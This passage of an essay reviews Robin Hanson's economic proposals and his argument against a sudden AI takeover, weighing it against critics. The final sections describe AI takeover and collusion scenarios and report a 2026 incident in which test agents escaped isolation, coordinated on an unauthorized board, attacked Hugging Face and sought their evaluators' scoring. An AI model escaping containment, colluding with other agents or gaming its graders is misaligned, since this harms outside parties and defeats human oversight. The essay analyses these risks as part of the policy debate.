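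So medical coverage probably saves lives among poor people who would otherwise go without it. Hanson can't easily dismiss this as a different question, since he counted Oregon, another comparison of people with and without insurance, as evidence for his side. The benefit isn't obviously poor value either, since Wyse and Meyer put the cost at $5.4 million per life saved, about half what the American government is normally willing to pay. RAND is still better evidence for people who already have decent insurance, and Hanson may well be right that more care does little for the average person in that group.

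None of this shows why people buy the care. They may want to show that they care, but they may also be frightened, trust a doctor who recommends one more test, or not know which treatments work. Hanson told Cowen that people who push medicine on their relatives don't much mind whether it works, because the relatives can't tell either. The RAND patients gave up good and bad care alike, which is consistent with his explanation but equally consistent with not knowing which care was good. People may also buy a treatment that saves lives in order to show that they care. A better test of the motive would be to give people clear information about which treatments work and see whether they use that information less when buying care for a relative, with the family watching, than when buying it privately for themselves.

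### Markets that embarrass managers

Some firms have run prediction markets on deadlines and sales. Hanson told Greenberg that the most successful ones covered topics on which no manager would express an opinion. Elsewhere, the market would contradict a manager's forecast and turn out to be right, and the firm would close it. He compared such a market to a very clever person with no social sense who blurts out the truth at executive meetings. He argued that managers often have motives other than accuracy for what they say, and that accurate forecasts can interfere with those motives.

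Poor forecasts don't seem to explain why firms close their prediction markets. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm. The markets beat the firms' own experts, with mean squared errors up to 25% smaller, although prices at Google had an optimistic bias. This makes Hanson's explanation more plausible, but accuracy can't show why a firm closes a market. To find out, someone would have to compare equally accurate markets and see whether those on managers' favorite subjects close sooner.

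Greenberg suggested a more innocent explanation, that a manager could close a market on a deadline for the good of the project. Deadlines are often meant to make people work faster, and a deadline may lose that effect if everyone can see a price that implies a 20% chance of meeting it.

Hanson's comparison with cost accounting shows why the first market is the hardest to introduce. If nobody in a firm tracks costs, the person who suggests it seems to be accusing a colleague of theft, but once everybody does, anyone who wants an exception looks suspicious. A market on one project's deadline likewise suggests that the project is late, but if every project had one, a manager would have to explain why hers shouldn't have one.

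### The sacred, and money fit for it

Hanson also thinks people dislike mixing money with things they hold sacred, including government. Greenberg compared this to paying your grandmother for Christmas dinner. Hanson said money also makes people imagine foul play. They readily suspect that a bettor would harm the public for profit, but rarely that an official would do so for a promotion.

Hanson had recently spent a year studying the sacred. He collected 64 features that people associate with it and grouped them into seven themes. The sociologist Émile Durkheim's theory that groups bind themselves together by sharing a view of what is sacred explains three of the themes: the bond itself, the high value people place on sacred things, and the trouble they take to show that they value them. The other four are that people set the sacred apart from ordinary things, that they idealize it, that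 they think they should feel it rather than calculate about it, and that ordinary objects can become sacred through contact with it.

Hanson also drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people see distant things abstractly and near things in detail. A patient sees her treatment up close while her friend sees it from far away, so they are likely to disagree about it. For medicine to bind them together, both have to see it as if from a distance, which helps them agree but makes them judge it less carefully.

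The combined theory is ingenious, but its good fit is weak evidence for it, because Hanson chose the second theory for explaining the themes that the first left over. It predicts, for example, that nurses talk about medicine in nearly as idealized a way as people who have hardly seen a hospital, which people who know nurses may doubt. It also has to account for the billions of dollars people now bet on elections. Perhaps people object less to a bet that only predicts who will govern than to one that decides a law.

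Hanson's remedy is sacred money. A special bank would exchange ordinary dollars for money that people could spend only on approved purposes, such as health, education or charity. A hospital could accept this money and use it to pay surgeons and janitors, who could exchange it at the bank for ordinary dollars. Bettors in a futarchy would use only sacred money, so nobody could accuse them of betting to buy a yacht. Greenberg said it sounded almost like a parody of an economist's solution, and Hanson laughed and agreed.

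They agreed that an investor must not be able to turn his winnings straight back into dollars. But the janitor can, so a successful investor could get around this by putting himself on the payroll of his own clinic, and the bank would have to police salaries. A trader who can spend his winnings only on good causes may also work less hard for them, although Servan-Schreiber's experience suggests that forecasting markets can work without real money.

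### Buying a stranger's future taxes

Hanson then described a proposal that he thinks has no losers. Actors and athletes have agents who take perhaps 10 to 15% of their income and help them earn more. Most people have no such agent, though the American government takes about 22% of their income on average without giving career advice. So Hanson would let the government auction a willing person's future income taxes. The winner, a tax career agent, pays now and collects the taxes later, and the government uses the proceeds instead of borrowing that money.

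Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year, pays 20% of it in tax and will work for another 30 years. Her taxes are $12,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, an investor would value them at

$12,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $184,000.

If the agent helps her raise her income by 10%, the taxes grow by $1,200 a year and are worth about $18,000 more. She gains four times as much, since she keeps 80% of the raise. The agent would pay for a $10,000 course that produced this raise but not a $30,000 one, although either course would be worth its price to the two of them combined.

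Interest rates partly determine whether anyone loses. If the government can borrow at 3%, the same $12,000 a year is worth about $235,000 to it, or $51,000 more than the investor's valuation. Some of that gap is fair compensation to the agent for bearing the loss if the woman falls ill or stops working. The public loses the rest unless the agent raises her income by a lot.

Most people Hanson told about the idea worried instead that the agent would sabotage them or spread malicious gossip. Greenberg thought that most agents would probably behave well, but that some would use psychological pressure or legal threats. Hanson pointed out that spouses, parents and employers can also manipulate people, and Greenberg answered that people can leave them.

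Hanson proposed some safeguards. A client would have an agent only if she consented, and she could wait until she found a bidder she trusted, perhaps an uncle or a church. She could also buy the right to her future taxes herself. If she later fell out with her agent, she could announce that she would listen only to somebody else, which would make the asset worth more to that person and encourage a sale. To make sales easier, Hanson would add a Harberger tax, under which the owner must name a price, pay a tax on it, and sell to anyone who offers that much.

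This gives the client a real way out, but if the agent names a price of $184,000, she needs that much money or a friend who has it. A 2% tax on that price would take almost $3,700 a year from an agent who collects $12,000, so bidders would offer the government less. Even an agent who never threatens anyone gains when she earns more, whether or not she is happy, so he would benefit if she gave up teaching for a better-paid job she hates.

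### Trust in elites, or in what people know

Hanson took the fear of agents as a sign of a broader desire for new institutions to come from elites and for elites to have a prominent role in running them. By elites he means people whom others generally agree to admire, including celebrities, the rich, and people with advanced degrees or positions at famous institutions. In his experience, new institutions usually had an elite backer, whom the public warmed to before considering the idea. Speculators don't seem like elites, especially if people imagine them trading in their pajamas. One remedy would be to require speculators to have a degree or a license, as law and medicine do.

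Hanson says he is one of the people nobody wants to hear these proposals from. Yet he is a professor with a doctorate, which makes him fairly elite by his own definition. Elite backing may help, but it clearly isn't enough, since Congress objected to the Policy Analysis Market even though the Pentagon's research agency backed it.

Greenberg thought that the sacred and elites were both part of the answer. He added that Hanson's ideas are very different from what people know, and that most people prefer a system that has worked tolerably to one they can't evaluate. He admitted that when he hears one of Hanson's proposals, he asks what the worst person in the world would do with it, and he isn't always confident that the result wouldn't be a calamity. Hanson replied that people happily try new phones and vacation spots, and live under electricity regulations they don't understand. He suspected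 that Greenberg was reacting less to a particular danger than to the lack of the usual reassuring signs, such as respected people in charge.

These accounts predict different things. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, resistance should fade as people see small trials work. If Hanson is right about hypocrisy, resistance should grow once the trials start giving people what they only claimed to want. If people object to the use of money, trials with points or prizes should do better than trials with cash. If the obstacle is status, the same trial should do better with an admired sponsor. Hanson's darts could test several of these predictions cheaply in a chain of restaurants.

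Hanson's best reply to Greenberg is that he doesn't need to persuade the average person. Many people love strange ideas and many want to improve the world, so he finds it puzzling that so few of them will run a small experiment. But Hanson himself gave Cowen an ordinary economic reason for this too, which is that society gives people far too little incentive to innovate. A restaurant that tried the darts would have to work out the rules itself, and if it sold more fish, the restaurant across the street could buy a dartboard and copy the idea the next day.

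## Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeover

Hanson made his case about AI elsewhere, mostly in the spring before he talked to Greenberg. He restated his position in the Overcoming Bias post *AI risk, again* on 3 March 2023 and defended it that month in an interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). In April he published a longer essay in Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).

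Hanson's argument goes back to a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thinks one AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, a sudden takeoff known as foom, and would then probably kill everyone. Hanson agrees that AI will transform the world and may eventually run it, but he doubts that a single project will get there before anyone else can react.

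### Growth in jumps

Hanson bases his forecast on the history of economic growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he divided two million years of estimated world output into three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so if growth sped up a hundredfold again, the economy would double about every 55 days.

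Growth by a factor of a few hundred takes eight or nine doublings, or about 130 years at the present rate. By that count the next jump is already overdue, as Hanson wrote in *Flexible Law Wins*. In 1998 he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. But by March 2023 he expected a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months.

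Two earlier transitions, or three if the appearance of humans counts, are too few to predict with any confidence when the next one will come. Hanson relies more on how they happened. He says large parts of the world sped up together, whereas in foom one tiny part would exterminate all the rest. His description broadly fits industry, which spread from Britain to much of the world, but it fits the first humans less well, since they began as a small population in Africa and outlasted every other human species.

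By "gradual" Hanson means that no single project gets far ahead of the others. Change would still be very fast and hard to adapt to. If the economy doubled every three months instead of every fifteen years, it would grow 60 times as fast, and fifty years would contain as many doublings as 3,000 years at today's pace. Hanson acknowledges in Quillette that people might see changes in one lifetime that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

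### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson told Hanania that his main objection to foom is that it looks unlikely even before anyone gets into the details. Most innovations make a modest difference to one industry or region, and the world's growth is the sum of many of them. Foom requires a project that hardly anyone had noticed to quickly outgrow everything else.

He also argued that superintelligence already exists in a sense. An ordinary corporation can do far more than any individual, and it can improve itself. Hanania offered the example of Walmart, which has stores all over the world and runs a supply chain that nobody could manage alone. Walmart doesn't take over because its competitors are improving too.

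Hanania objected that humans improve their societies vastly faster than chimpanzees do, so a being much smarter than humans might similarly outpace them. Hanson replied that intelligence already varies between companies, and a fund that bought shares in the smartest ones would not beat the market. This reply is weak because share prices already include the growth investors expect, so smart companies may grow faster than others even if the fund does not beat the market. Humans also staff all of these companies, so the differences between them are a poor guide to something well outside the human range.

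Hanson's argument about rival AIs is better. Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous request is telling an AI to copy a strawberry molecule by molecule, which it might do in a way that destroys the world. Hanson said this assumes there is only one such AI, and that if there were a million, each would have to make its strawberry without provoking the others.

### Multiplying the conditions

In Quillette, Hanson breaks foom down into several assumptions. An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than earlier methods and works across a very wide range of tasks. The advance stays within one project. The AI becomes an agent with its own goals instead of remaining a tool. Its goals change radically as it grows. Its owners don't notice, although they have strong reasons to test and monitor a valuable product. Hanson considers each assumption unlikely and puts the chance of the whole scenario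 at much less than 1%.

Hanson does not give a probability for each step, but invented numbers can illustrate his argument. If five conditions each have a 30% chance, the chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. This is correct only if each 30% is the chance of that condition *given that the earlier ones hold*. If an AI did improve at enormous speed, rivals would have little time to copy it and its owners little time to test it, so the later conditions would become more likely. At 70% each, the chance that all five hold is about 17%.

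The list of conditions may also shrink to three. Companies now deliberately build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers want them. And an AI's goals don't have to change as it grows if they were wrong from the start and nobody noticed.

| Chance of each condition | All five needed | Only three needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| 70% | 17% | 34% |

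To reach Hanson's estimate, a person therefore has to think that all five conditions are necessary and give them an average probability below about 40% each. Listing the conditions is useful because people then have to say which one they disagree about. But the low final estimate comes from the probabilities they assign, and historical rarity is only a rough guide to those.

### Shapira and the bomb

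Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who shares most of Yudkowsky's worries, replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that he could not work out when Hanson's method of extending past trends was supposed to apply. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, he argued, someone would calculate the effects of the blast. They wouldn't ask whether an economic change that takes minutes fits a historical pattern in which such changes take decades.

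Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve, and that logical possibility was not enough to support a series of unlikely assumptions. Shapira based his view on the kinds of program he believes are possible, including fairly simple designs that could plan their way to almost any outcome. He sees no reason why the path from present AI to the first of these should be long.

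The bomb example works because physicists understand bombs. Nobody has a comparable theory of an AI that redesigns itself, so Shapira's short path is an assumption as well. But the lack of a theory also makes it hard to justify a probability as low as Hanson's. The exchange makes foom look speculative, but it doesn't show that foom almost certainly won't happen.

Hanson also expects a system that has outgrown the world to have enormous problems coordinating its own parts, as large firms do. Shapira thinks that a superintelligence could solve those problems, and that the difficulty of keeping a group of humans in line is little evidence of how hard it would be to control something much smarter than any of them. Hanson answered part of this well by pointing out that the AI's superintelligence can't be the reason its owners missed its early growth, because it isn't superintelligent yet at that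 stage.

The remaining possibility is that developers miss a problem through ordinary negligence. Hanson says that a decade-long transition would give today's standard testing plenty of time to reveal a problem. Software testing is less reliable than that, however. Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years even though nothing was concealing it.

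### Doom without foom

Hanson and Shapira debated in 2024 on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. A serious difficulty for Hanson's position is that an AI catastrophe may not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, expects much smoother progress than Yudkowsky does and still worries about AIs seizing power. Over several years, people could hand over factories, money and weapons to many different AIs that each seemed to behave well. The AIs could then act together once they no longer needed human cooperation.

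Hanson's figure of less than 1% doesn't cover a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everyone else's property and most humans are killed or starve. He discusses that scenario separately in Quillette. He says such revolutions are possible with or without AI; for example, working adults could kill all the retirees tomorrow and take their savings. In his view, legal punishment and social disapproval do more than kindness to prevent this, and anyone who starts one revolution has to worry about being the target of the next.

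Hanson's comparison with retirees is less reassuring than he makes it sound. Workers expect to retire one day, and many have parents, but an AI will never become human. AIs might still fear each other, as Hanson suggests, but that fear protects humans only if the AIs can't agree on a rule that protects AIs and leaves humans out.

Hanson has more practical suggestions for peaceful disruption, such as AI suddenly taking most jobs. People who owned no AI, computer hardware or land could then lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living. He suggests that they, or benefactors acting for them, buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance" in advance, which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that AIs need. He prefers this to a local tax on AI because the new industry might be concentrated in a few countries. The insurance would help only while courts still enforced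 the contracts.

AIs might also get rich slowly by taking advantage of owners who can't follow what the AIs are doing. Economists call the resulting gains agency rents, and human managers collect them too. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the intelligence gap between an AI and its owner. Hanson replies that the economics literature so far doesn't support that. His reply is reasonable, but economists have only been able to study agents about as intelligent as their employers.

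### Fear of unlike descendants

Hanson also thinks that much of the strong fear of AI is partiality, a preference for one's own kind over descendants who are different. In Quillette he calls this "othering", the habit of treating a group as suspect because it seems dangerously unlike us.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (April 2023), Hanson argues that people would find any distant future disturbing if they saw it clearly. He expects human values to keep changing even without AI, perhaps into something people today would hate. When he asked people why they worried much more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, most presumed that future humans would share far more of their values than AIs would, but they could say little about why. He fears that voters who glimpse the future will stop this change and then the next one, until progress ends.

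Hanson is an unusual kind of optimist. Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually and to be quite unlike humans, but thinks people should regard these later rulers as descendants. He feels this most strongly about emulations of human brains, which he considers far more human than other kinds of AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He thinks people should be wary of anyone who wants extreme control over the future, and he notes that in Yudkowsky's story both humans and AIs want it. He shares Hanson's discomfort to that extent, but he is not persuaded that the fear of AI is mostly prejudice.

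People can object to being killed without caring whether the killer is a human or a machine. Hanson responds by asking how sure they are that their human descendants would never kill an older generation. That's a fair question, but generations have replaced each other many times without the young massacring the old, and AIs have no such record. Even if partiality explains why people fear AIs, the fear may still be justified. Hanson's account of hidden motives in medicine has the same limit.

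### The argument in 2026

Many people who worry about AI now expect a somewhat different scenario from the one Hanson attacked. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarizes their view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, progress will speed up dramatically, and systems far more capable than any human will soon follow. None of this requires a single secret project, so Hanson's objection to one project overtaking the world doesn't apply to most of it.

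So far, competition in AI looks much more like the crowded industry Hanson expects than like one laboratory leaving everyone behind. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another, according to Zvi (2026) in *AI #195*. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they keep to themselves, so one company could have a larger private lead.

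His predictions about timing have held up worse. In the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he described a boom in AI roughly every thirty years and said, wrongly, that the current one was past its peak. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem.

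Zvi wrote in November 2026 that AI capabilities were "advancing scary fast". He thinks superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down. That is one observer's judgment, but it is much sooner than a transition sometime in the next few centuries. Even so, fast progress isn't foom if several rivals keep up with each other.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to extrapolating from the kind of trend Hanson favors. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they explain that AI has automated only a tiny part of the economy, so extending that share in a straight line puts full automation centuries away. They prefer to count the main abilities AI still lacks and ask how quickly it acquired earlier ones as computing power grew. They don't expect full automation soon, but they expect it much sooner than Hanson does.

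Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will speed up growth. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in growth within three years. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects a slower effect, because the tasks that people still do will hold back the ones that machines do quickly. If AI eventually automates nearly all of those too, he thinks growth in income per person could exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% in America over the last 150 years. Growth in Hanson's next growth mode would be far faster, with the economy doubling every three months and so growing sixteenfold in a year.

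The events of the summer of 2026 are harder to fit with Hanson's views. He had long said, including in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He argued that nobody could have designed brakes before knowing roughly how heavy and fast a car would be. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would change his mind if AIs got out of control in high-stakes uses. He didn't count an AI cheating in a video game, just as he wouldn't take a backpack without a lock as a sign that someone will break into his house. Break-ins at nearby houses would make him consider a better lock.

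In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another company's systems is much closer to a burglary than to an unlocked backpack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a retrospective on the year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the company's first, incomplete admission to the end of July.

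People did detect the attack, and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. Hanson could fairly say that tests exist to bring out such behavior. But he was counting on tests to reveal problems before anyone outside got hurt, and this one failed to contain the agents. The incident also weakens his argument that many AIs would keep each other in check, since hundreds of them cooperated instead. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluators were scoring them, which is very different from wanting to take over the world.
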